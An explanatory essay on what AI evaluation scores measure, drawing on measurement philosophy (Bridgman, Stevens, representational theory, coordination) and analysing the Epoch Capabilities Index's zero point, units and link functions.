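# What stays fixed in AI evaluation scores: definitions, conventions and changes of deployment

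## Evaluation scores, procedures and scales

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how it affects people. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks or situations, records what happens and usually summarizes the results as a number, such as the share of tasks passed, the rate of harmful answers or a position on an index. Developers use these numbers to compare a new model with the last one, customers use them to choose products, and safety teams use them to decide whether a system needs more safeguards before release.

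An evaluation score depends partly on the system and partly on whoever set up the test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the difficulty of evaluating AI to one that social scientists have faced for over fifty years in measuring ideology or democracy, where the concept is abstract, people disagree about what it means, and nobody can observe it directly. Another evaluator who makes different but equally sensible choices may get a different number from the same system. A claim about a score can therefore be true under one set of choices and false under another, so it helps to know which claims depend on those choices.

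### One score taken apart

Take an invented result: "the assistant passed 82 of 100 tasks." The assistant here is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) with some software around it that lets it do office work. The sentence reads like a plain count, as if of apples. But somebody had to settle all of this before there was anything to count:

- The tasks: which hundred, who wrote them, and what larger body of work they stand for.
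- The thing under test. Wallach and colleagues use "system" both for a single model and for a set of connected software parts that includes at least one model, so a score needs a note of which it was.
- The prompt, meaning the written instructions that the model gets along with each task.
- The tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, and any limit on time or money.
- The number of attempts, and what happens between them. Does the assistant find out why its first attempt failed?
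- The scoring rule, and the judge who applies it: a person, an ordinary program or another model.
- The unit. Here each passed task adds one to the count, whether a person would need three minutes for it or three days.

A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, including the prompts, tools, limits and retries. Evaluators also call it a scaffold when the model is an agent, meaning that it takes a series of actions on its own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and it leaves much of the harness unspecified. Two laboratories can therefore run the same benchmark with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, and both can truthfully report a score on it.

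Suppose the assistant passed 74 tasks on the first try and another 8 on the second. Its score is 74 with one attempt allowed and 82 with two. Suppose also that the scoring program checks only whether a spreadsheet has the right total at the bottom, and that a bookkeeper reading through the 82 passes would reject 11 as unusable. Counting only the passes the bookkeeper would accept gives a score of 71. All three scores describe the same work but measure different things, so none of them is the real score with the others as distortions of it.

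### Operational definitions and conventions

The physicist Percy Bridgman analyzed length in the same way. He had practical reasons to care about measurement, because he reached such high pressures in his laboratory that every existing gauge broke down and he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". An operational definition therefore defines a quantity by the procedure that yields its value.

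To measure the length of a house lot, a surveyor lays a rod along the edge, marks where it ends, moves it up to the mark, repeats, and counts. This description leaves out the rod's temperature, whether gravity distorts it when it stands upright, and whether it is a magnet. In principle, it should also include the path and speed at which the surveyor moves the rod from one mark to the next. Nobody specifies these because, as Bridgman explains, experience so far has shown that such details make no difference to the result, though more accurate instruments might one day show that they do. An evaluator who leaves the prompt or the retry limit out of a write-up makes the same kind of assumption, usually with far less experience to support it.

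To measure a large tract of land, a surveyor sights angles with a theodolite instead of using a rod, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. Measuring the distance to a star requires further assumptions. Bridgman argues that, strictly, a new set of operations makes a new concept and should get a new name. He allows the old name for practical reasons, as long as the two procedures agree within experimental error wherever both can be applied. Evaluations can fairly be held to the same standard, so two tests should share the label "coding ability" only to the extent that they agree about the systems both cover. Philosophers dispute whether a procedure defines a quantity or only detects it, but on either view one needs to know the procedure.

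Some parts of a procedure are conventions, which are choices that the evidence does not force and that others could reasonably make differently. Examples are a zero point, a success level or a list of tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a case from the nineteenth-century physicist Ernst Mach. The liquids in thermometers expand at different rates, and the ratios between those rates change as the liquids warm. Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly with temperature until somebody picks a standard liquid, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning before then.

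Some conventions suit their purpose better than others, so the choice between them need not be a whim. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary in principle, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out, the choice of fixed points for thermometers involved complex empirical considerations. In AI evaluation, one attempt per task is the natural choice if the eventual user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, but several attempts make more sense if a program can check each answer and discard the failures. Once the conventions are in place, the assistant's score of 82 is a finding like any other, not something anyone decides.

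### From a loose concept to a number

People usually care about the hundred tasks only as evidence of a construct, the property that a test is meant to measure, such as coding ability or harmlessness. Wallach and colleagues adapt a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that connects the construct to the score in four steps. The first is the background concept, the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word. The evaluator narrows this to an explicit definition, called the systematized concept, and then uses the definition to build instruments, such as classifiers, guidelines for human raters and rules for combining their verdicts. Applying the instruments to data produces the measurements.

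Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The loose concept takes in every group and every sense of "demeaning". To make it precise, an evaluator might choose particular groups and then list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, with the definition that the extent of demeaning text in an answer is the number of times these patterns occur. Then come the practical decisions. Should sociolinguists do the counting, or members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training? The same chain for the invented assistant stands beside theirs here:

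| Step | Demeaning text | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All that people mean by "demeaning" | "Good at office work" |
| Systematized concept | Occurrences of listed patterns about chosen groups | Share of a stated range of clerical jobs done without human correction |
| Instrument | Raters, written guidelines, a rule for adding counts | Task set, harness, scoring program |
| Measurement | A count for each answer, or a total for many | 82 of 100 |

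The chain is mainly useful for showing where a disagreement lies. If someone objects that office work includes calming an angry customer, they are disputing the definition, and improving the scoring program won't answer the objection. Someone who complains that the program marks a correct date as wrong because of its format accepts the definition and has found a fault in the instrument. In the demeaning-text case, Wallach et al. imagine a colleague who notices that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. Even raters who followed that list perfectly would miss them.

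Checking the whole chain is hard because abstract concepts have no agreed set of true values to compare the scores against. The source of the data also matters because, as Wallach and colleagues note, the population and the method of sampling from it determine whether a measurement holds beyond the cases tested, and for which other cases. If all hundred office tasks came from the files of a single accounting firm, the score of 82 primarily describes performance on that firm's files.

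### What the numbers support

Readers who see only a number may do arithmetic with it that the procedure behind it does not support. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members ended about as far apart as they began. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been their test case, thought they were really disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, and then asking what kind of scale it produces.

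Temperature shows the difference. At 10 degrees Celsius a thermometer in Fahrenheit reads 50, and at 20 degrees Celsius it reads 68. The Celsius figure has doubled while the Fahrenheit figure has grown by 36 per cent, though the air outside is the same air. So 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The trouble comes from the zero, which on both scales is a matter of agreement. Differences are safer. To convert, one computes F = (9/5)C + 32, and when one reading is subtracted from another the 32 drops out:

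F₁ − F₂ = (9/5)(C₁ − C₂)

A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and the two are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Whether "it warmed twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday" is true doesn't depend on the scale either, because the claim compares two differences.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an admissible transformation, which means it changes the numbers without losing any information the scale represents. Stevens classified scales by which transformations they allow. Numbers on a scale that allows a wider range of transformations support fewer conclusions.

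| Scale type | What one can compare | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also order | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Also ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass, duration |

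Stevens classed counts with the ratio scales in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later used the name "absolute" for scales with a natural unit, which include probabilities and counts of separate things. These scales allow no transformation.

A statement is meaningful on a scale if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, gives the example that "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" has no truth value until someone names a unit, whereas "the mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in every unit. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the case of a man who claims to weigh twice as much as an elephant, which is meaningful because it is false whether weight is measured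 in pounds, kilograms or any other unit.

Suppose the assistant passes 82 tasks and a rival passes 41. The assistant passed twice as many of these tasks, since a count of tasks supports ratios. Saying that it is twice as capable is a claim about the construct, and the count alone does not establish what kind of scale it provides for that construct. It may provide only an order. In that case, if three assistants pass 82, 62 and 42 tasks, it would be equally valid to report the squares of those counts, 6,724, 3,844 and 1,764. The order is the same, but the middle assistant is no longer halfway between the others. Claiming that it is halfway in ability requires a further argument that equal steps in passes are equal steps in ability.

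Averages of ordinal grades have the same problem, because they depend on the numbers used to code the grades. Suppose a judge grades answers poor, fair or good. One assistant gets poor, poor and good, and another gets fair three times. If the grades are coded 1, 2 and 3, the averages are about 1.7 and 2, so the second assistant scores higher. If they are coded 1, 2 and 5, which keeps the order, the averages are about 2.3 and 2, so the first scores higher. The second assistant has the higher median under both codings, fair rather than poor. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal grades, since they often lead to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions drawn from them.

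Suppes gives a less obvious case in which a psychologist divides an ordinal test score by the subject's age. A seven-year-old with a score of 3 comes out below a twelve-year-old with a score of 7 (3/7 is less than 7/12). Relabeling the 3 as a 6 keeps the order of the test scores but puts the younger child ahead. Points per dollar, or per hour of computing, would fail in the same way if the points only rank the systems, even if the dollars are measured exactly.

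### Taking a score into use

Then an insurance company buys the assistant. A deployment context consists of the users, tasks, language, instructions, tools, safeguards and stakes involved in using a system, and here all of them are new. Bookkeepers wrote the test tasks in tidy English, whereas the company's clerks write in Polish, in half-sentences, about claims with pages missing. The company's instructions forbid the assistant to promise a payment. The assistant can read the claims database but cannot open the web, and a safety filter withholds medical details, including some needed to decide claims. The stakes are also higher, since a wrong answer may leave a sick person without money rather than lose one point on a test.

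A change in the stakes may leave the pass rate unchanged and still turn 82 from a good result into an unacceptable one. The other items on the list can change how often the assistant succeeds, so Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. In the favourable case, called measurement invariance, systems equal in the measured property get the same expected scores in every context compared.

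A statement about evaluation scores depends on a convention if changing the convention, with the model held fixed, can change whether the statement is true. Suppose the assistant passes 74 tasks with one attempt and 82 with two, and a competitor passes 77 and 80. "The assistant passed more tasks than the competitor" is true with two attempts and false with one, while "both passed more than 70" is true either way. Often the easiest way to fix a claim that depends on a convention is to state the convention in it. "With two attempts, the assistant passed more" remains true whichever number of attempts an evaluator chooses, because it specifies which results are being compared.

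Changing an evaluation procedure differs in practice from an admissible transformation, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The conversion takes only arithmetic, and we know beforehand what it will preserve. Allowing two attempts instead of one, or using a different set of tasks, can require a new run whose result nobody can work out in advance. A model may answer the same task differently on different days, so the evaluator should first repeat the test with nothing changed to see how much the score varies. Changing one choice at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. For example, a second attempt may help only when the assistant has a tool for checking its first.

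Some choices that change the score are errors rather than conventions. If the scoring program rejects correct dates because of their format, fixing it will raise the score, as allowing an extra attempt might. But no reasonable evaluator would defend the old program as another way of measuring the same thing, so the old score needs to be corrected.

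## Whether the procedure defines the quantity

Suppose a laboratory gives two coding models the same 100 tasks. Its procedure, P, fixes the tasks, the prompt and the scoring program and allows one attempt per task. Model A passes 82 tasks and model B passes 41. A second laboratory changes only the wording of the prompt and gets 70 for A and 52 for B. Did the two laboratories measure the same quantity?

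People could describe the first result in at least three ways: "A passed 82 of 100 tasks under procedure P", "A is better at coding than B" and "A is twice as good at coding as B". Whether the second laboratory's numbers count against any of these depends on what one takes a measurement to be, and four answers to that question matter here. Eran Tal, who surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks they mostly highlight different aspects of measurement and don't compete directly. But they have different implications for what an evaluator should do when the prompt changes.

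### A new procedure, a new quantity

A strict operationalist, who takes literally Bridgman's rule that new operations make a new concept, would say that the laboratories measured two different things. On this view, A has one coding ability under the first prompt and another under the second, so it isn't odd that their values differ.

Bridgman took this lesson from Einstein. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't, however far apart they are. But judging this for distant events takes a different operation from judging it for events in one place. Einstein's operation was to check whether light from each event reaches the midpoint between them at the same time, and the result depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that anyone who had asked how to make the judgment would have seen beforehand that the word "simultaneous" might not carry over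 to distant events. Length was another case. We can board a slow street car and measure it with a metre stick as if it stood still, but we can't board a star or a cathode particle. Einstein used other operations for fast-moving bodies, so Bridgman concluded that Einstein's "length" does not mean the same as ours.

The main objection is that strict operationalism leaves no room for a mistaken test. If "coding ability" means whatever P yields, then P measures coding ability by definition, and, as the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasized, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid. The physicist Henry Margenau argued in *Philosophical problems concerning the meaning of measurement in physics* (1958) that if measurement were exempt from analysis, nobody should ever ask which of two conflicting measurements is correct, yet scientists ask this continually. An operationalist can still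 reject a run in which the scoring program crashed, since that run departed from P. But if the program does exactly what P prescribes and rejects correct answers, we can call that a fault only if we mean something by "coding ability" beyond what P yields.

The philosopher Carl Hempel worried that defining each concept by its measurement procedure would produce too many concepts. In AI evaluation, ten prompts, five limits on attempts and four harnesses would define 200 different coding abilities, and a finding about one would imply nothing about the other 199. Hempel thought that science aims at a simple, unified account of the world, and that reaching it often requires changing the operations that first defined a concept.

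Operationalists can reply that one ability may lie behind all 200 procedures, but Hempel assumes this when he needs to show it. Hasok Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Bridgman was wary of concluding that two methods measure one thing, even when their results matched. By the same reasoning, someone who has tested models on writing single functions needs some evidence that the label "coding ability" still fits when they apply it to month-long projects.

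The reply gives up the strict definition, however. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists also came to treat operational definitions as provisional. Edward Tolman, for example, used the time since a rat's last feeding as his working definition of hunger, without denying that hunger is a feeling. In 1927 Bridgman had already suggested that an unobservable quantity counts as physically real if several distinct operations lead to it. In his view, stress inside a solid body passed this test, but the electric field failed because it can be detected only through the force and charge that define it. By that standard, coding ability would count as real only if several independent tests led to it.

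### One property behind both procedures

Realists say that measurement estimates a property that exists whether or not anyone measures it. For a realist, 82 and 70 may both be estimates of A's coding ability, and either or both may be poor. This view fits how scientists talk about error and explains why they try to reduce it. On this view, different methods often agree because they respond to the same facts.

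The psychologist Denny Borsboom defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, adopts the same causal standard. By this standard, a test of coding ability can be invalid even if its scores rise and fall with that ability, because something else might be causing both.

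So a realist who hears about the new prompt asks what caused A to lose 12 passes. Perhaps the second prompt demands a format that A often gets wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab classes sensitivity to formatting as construct-irrelevant variance, a systematic effect on scores from something other than the intended property. But working programmers also have to follow formats, so this skill could count as part of coding. Realism alone can't settle which property "coding" refers to, or whether there is only one. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects and too vague a boundary to fit on one scale without losing meaning, and coding may well be one of them.

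Even if the property exists, scores alone may not reveal it. Suppose many models take two coding tests and two mathematics tests. Scores on tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64, and scores on tests of different kinds at 0.32 (a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Here are two explanations:

- There are two abilities, coding and mathematics, which correlate with each other at 0.5, and each test correlates at 0.8 with its own ability. Tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests of different kinds at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.
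- There is one general ability, which contributes 0.32 to the correlation between any two tests. Two special abilities, unrelated to it and to each other, each add another 0.32 between tests of the same kind, which makes 0.64.

The numbers are invented, but Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that these two structures can imply the same observed correlations. More scores of the same kind won't distinguish them. An intervention might, and AI developers can intervene in ways that psychologists can't, for instance by changing a model's training data and seeing which scores change. But interventions that change only one ability are rare.

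So in practice, evaluators have to build a case from several sorts of evidence. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that someone wants to make. If a system answers 15 of 20 mathematical olympiad problems, one could claim that it will also do well on textbook linear algebra questions. That claim is about something one can observe directly, which they call a criterion, and the olympiad results are reasonable evidence for it. One could also claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, but this is a claim about a construct and needs much more support.

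Their framework has five kinds of validity, and applied to "A is better at coding than B" they lead to questions such as these:

- Content: do the tasks include debugging and design, or only short functions?
- Criterion: do the scores predict how useful developers find each model?
- Construct: do the scores agree with other coding tests more closely than with tests of something else?
- External: does the result hold in other programming languages and in messier projects?
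- Consequential: what happens once people act on the scores? Developers may start training for the test, for example.

Salaudeen and colleagues hold that validity depends on the claim and its context as well as on the test, and they acknowledge that Borsboom sees it differently. The textbook keeps both ideas, using the causal standard to define validity and evidence to establish it. That seems better, because without the causal standard it is hard to say what the evidence is meant to show.

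### Numbers as a map of an ordering

The representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and others developed, starts from comparisons that need no numbers. Put two rods side by side and see which one sticks out. Write a ≽ b for "a is at least as long as b", and a ∘ b for the two rods laid end to end. To measure length is to find a rule φ that gives every rod a number so that

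a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b)

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

A representation theorem states the conditions on the comparisons under which such a rule exists. One condition is transitivity: if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. A uniqueness theorem then states that any two rules satisfying both lines differ only by a positive factor, φ′ = kφ, so only the unit is left to choose. Without the second line, the result is only an ordinal scale. If the conditions hold, the uniqueness theorem therefore separates convention from finding exactly.

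Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to treat AI in the same way, replacing rods with AI systems and "is at least as long as" with "is at least as capable as". The conditions could easily fail. Suppose three models rank A, B, C at debugging, B, C, A at adding features and C, A, B at writing documentation, and call one model more capable than another if it wins in most of these areas. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No assignment of numbers can represent these comparisons. Yet if an evaluator adds up passes across the three areas, the totals will always produce a consistent ranking, because numbers are transitive even when the comparisons behind them are not.

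"Twice as capable" needs still more structure. Two equal rods laid end to end make a length twice as great, but it isn't clear how to combine two models in a similar way. If two copies of A give identical answers, and the pair gets credit for any task that either copy passes, the pair still passes 82. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that one can also build additive scales for two attributes from their joint effect, such as the effect of temperature and pressure on the volume of a gas. Models and tasks might take the place of temperature and pressure, with the chance of success as the joint effect. But this would require that if A is more likely than B to pass one task, it is at least as likely as B to pass every other. A model that is strong in one programming language and weak in another could break this condition.

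A comes out ahead with both prompts, so one order represents both sets of comparisons. The theory does not help us decide which comparisons count as "coding". Its critics say it covers only the mathematics of scales and leaves out designing instruments, calibrating them and finding errors. Perrier wants to combine it with those practices. He also holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose, a view close to Bridgman's. So far this is a sketch of a research programme, and someone still has to show that real AI systems satisfy the conditions.

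### Correcting the instrument and the concept together

Mach's puzzle about thermometer liquids is circular, because we need a trustworthy thermometer to find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and we can't build one without already knowing that. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. According to Tal's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have worked on it recently accept that nobody can answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring temperature?" separately. People made progress by improving the two answers in turn, a process that Chang calls epistemic iteration.

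People first sorted things into hotter and colder by crude means such as touch. They trusted thermoscopes, which show that something has become hotter without putting a number on it, because these mostly agreed with touch. But lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice water and cold to one that has been in a hot bath. A thermoscope gives the same reading in both cases, and people came to believe it over their hands. Thermometers with numbers came later and allowed more precise tests of theories about heat, which led to better thermometers. At each step people relied on the existing standard while correcting part of it.

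The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood ran into the problem at high temperatures. Mercury vaporized in his kilns, so he used pieces of clay, which shrink in great heat, and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. He later converted his scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with both the mercury and clay scales. He calculated that his air-furnace reached 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell recognized the error without a better thermometer. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat. The extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not justify the large gap that Wedgwood's figures implied between red heat and silver's melting point.

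Chang uses this case to answer Hempel. Ordinary operations that measured nothing, such as burning more fuel or leaving a hot object to cool, connected kiln temperatures to everyday ones. An operationalist who uses links like these can extend a concept step by step and check each step, so science need not break up into hundreds of separate concepts.

In *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology*, David Kellen and colleagues argue that the problem arises whenever researchers infer a quantity they can't observe from variables they can. They blame psychology's slow progress partly on a failure to acknowledge it. AI evaluators are in the same position. On this account, neither the old prompt nor the new one has special authority, and an evaluator should check both against whatever else is known about the two models. For example, the evaluator could compare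 each prompt's results with what programmers found after a month with each model. The comparison might give a reason to correct a prompt, or to split "coding" into working from a full specification and working from a vague request.

The weakness is that people can also manufacture agreement. When Dalton proposed that elements combine in whole-number proportions, some of the best measurements disagreed with him, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming that he was right. This worked well for chemistry, but an evaluator who is convinced that the newer model must be better, and who drops the tasks it fails, is doing something rather similar. Daniell's result for silver was useful because nobody had adjusted it to agree with Wedgwood's clay.

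### Three claims from one result

The four positions treat the three descriptions of A's result as follows.

| Position | "82 of 100 passed under P" | "Better at coding than B" | "Twice as good at coding as B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict operationalism | True if the run followed P | True only if "coding" means passing tasks under P | True only if "good" means the number passed under P |
| Realism | True, and evidence about a property | True if A has more of the property | True only if the property itself comes in ratios |
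| Representational theory | A fact that may help to order the models | Needs comparisons that form a consistent order | Needs more structure than an order |
| Coordination | An instrument reading | Provisional, and stronger if independent tests agree | Premature without a well-tested scale |

A hypothetical case from Stanford AIMS Lab tests these verdicts. A coding benchmark gives nearly the same rankings on every run and passes every check of internal consistency. However, its tasks come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are reproducing solutions they memorized from that site in training. Suppose this is also true of P's tasks and of model A, while B was not trained on the site. Anyone who repeats P will still count 82 passes, so the first claim stands. But the scores are no evidence for the second claim, which may well be false.

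The second laboratory's result doesn't confirm that A is better. A came out ahead under both prompts, but both laboratories used the same leaked tasks, so memorization helped A both times. The representational theorist's conditions wouldn't expose the problem either, since memorized scores can form a consistent order. A test on tasks that haven't leaked could expose it. Suppose a third laboratory writes 100 new tasks of the same kind, and A passes 38 while B passes 43.

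A realist can now say that the first laboratory was probably wrong about which model codes better. A strict operationalist has to say that it was right about one quantity and that the third laboratory measured another, though the disagreement is a good reason to stop calling both "coding ability". Both would advise the first laboratory to withdraw its advertisement, but only the realist can explain to a customer who bought A why the advertisement was mistaken. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a measurement that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Here, the first laboratory's result still shows that A is good at reproducing published solutions to tutorial problems, which may be what some customers want.

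The claim that A is "twice as good" as B was doubtful even before anyone knew about the leak, because the ratio of their passes depends on the prompt and on how hard the tasks are. The ratio was 2 under the first prompt and about 1.35 under the second. On an easier set of 100 tasks, where B passes 60, A could not score twice as high however well it codes, because it would need 120 passes.

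## Zero points, units and distances on capability indexes

A model that passes 41 hard tasks has done more than one that passes 41 easy tasks, but both have the same pass count. One remedy is to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together from one table of results. School examiners use this method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

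The research organisation Epoch AI applies a version of it to AI in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The edition of 1 September 2026 puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. The claim that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5 needs only an ordinal scale. The claim that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 needs an interval scale, and the claim that GPT-5 is 19 per cent more capable than GPT-4 needs a ratio scale.

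### From a table of scores to one number

The index starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the table is empty, because nobody runs every model on every test. When Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which left about four cells in five blank. Averaging whatever scores a model happens to have would favour models that had taken only easy tests. So they assumed that every score follows one formula:

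score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- m is a model, b is a benchmark, and the score is a share between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m. After rescaling, this is its ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
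- σ is the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Here it is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which has the shape of a flattened S.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well, but it can't distinguish between models far above or far below it.

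A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly by finding the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores in the table. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Ho and colleagues looked for the single best set of values. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each unknown, and Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval around it. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model is beyond the test's range.

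The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues, who made this assumption for simplicity, say it isn't true. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation.

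### The zero and the unit

If we add 7 to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same, because the formula uses only the difference C_m − D_b. They also stay the same if we multiply all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and divide all slopes by 10. The zero and the unit are conventions, since all these versions fit the scores equally well.

Ho and colleagues fixed them with WinoGrande, an older language test, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The current fit makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If C_S and C_G are the values of those two models before rescaling, the conversion is

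ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S)/(C_G − C_S)

Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says that it may revisit the two anchors.

The table below converts the values that Ho and colleagues published before any rescaling, to show what the conversion leaves unchanged. The second column of figures uses the two ECI anchors, and the last uses an invented scale that puts GPT-4 at 0 and GPT-5 at 100.

| | Original scale | Anchors at 130 and 150 | GPT-4 at 0, GPT-5 at 100 |
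|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 100 |
| Second gap divided by first gap | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 divided by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.46 | 1.15 | 5 |

GPT-5 is 46, 15 or 400 per cent "more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on where the scale's zero is set. The comparison of the two gaps is the same on all three scales, just as a comparison of two temperature differences is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So if the formula is right, the ECI is an interval scale, and the claim that GPT-5 is 19 per cent more capable than GPT-4 has no meaning on it.

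The factor of 4 is only an estimate. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-4 stands at 126.2 with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is fixed at 130, could be anywhere from zero to over 9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because the conversion sets them to 130 and 150 in every plausible version of the fit, not because anyone knows their capability exactly. The other models' intervals therefore describe positions relative to these two. If Epoch AI had used GPT-4 as an anchor instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 would have no interval and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have one.

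A new fit can move individual models on the scale, as well as shift and stretch the scale itself. The program estimates everything together, so Epoch AI warns that values may move slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed. Suppose an old model scored 50% on each of four benchmarks that the fit places at a difficulty of 120, which puts the model at about 120. Later, several new models also score 50% on those benchmarks, but their results elsewhere put them at about 124. The program will now place the four benchmarks higher than before, and the old model will rise with them without being retested.

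Such revisions can also change the order of models. An Epoch AI page based on an earlier edition lists LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from 2023, at 111.7 and Google's Gemma 7B at 111.2. In the September 2026 edition, LLaMA-65B is at 109.7 and Gemma 7B is at 111.6. New scores for the two models may account for part of this change. Both models have intervals more than 12 points wide in the September edition, so their order was never well established.

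### How the curve sets the distances

Distances on the index also depend on the link function. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Gregory Lewis illustrates this with three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. If the link function is a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score p corresponds to x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which puts the models at about −1, 0 and 2. The second is 1 unit above the first, and the third is 2 units above the second.

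These distances came from the logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves would give different distances. The Cauchy curve, σ(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly, so it takes a larger lead to reach a score of 88%. The normal curve approaches them faster than the logistic curve. The simplest choice is a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%.

| Link function | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
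|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 2.53 | 2.9 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across curves. All four curves put the models in the same order and show a larger second gap than first, but the second gap is twice as large only for the logistic curve and, roughly, the normal one.

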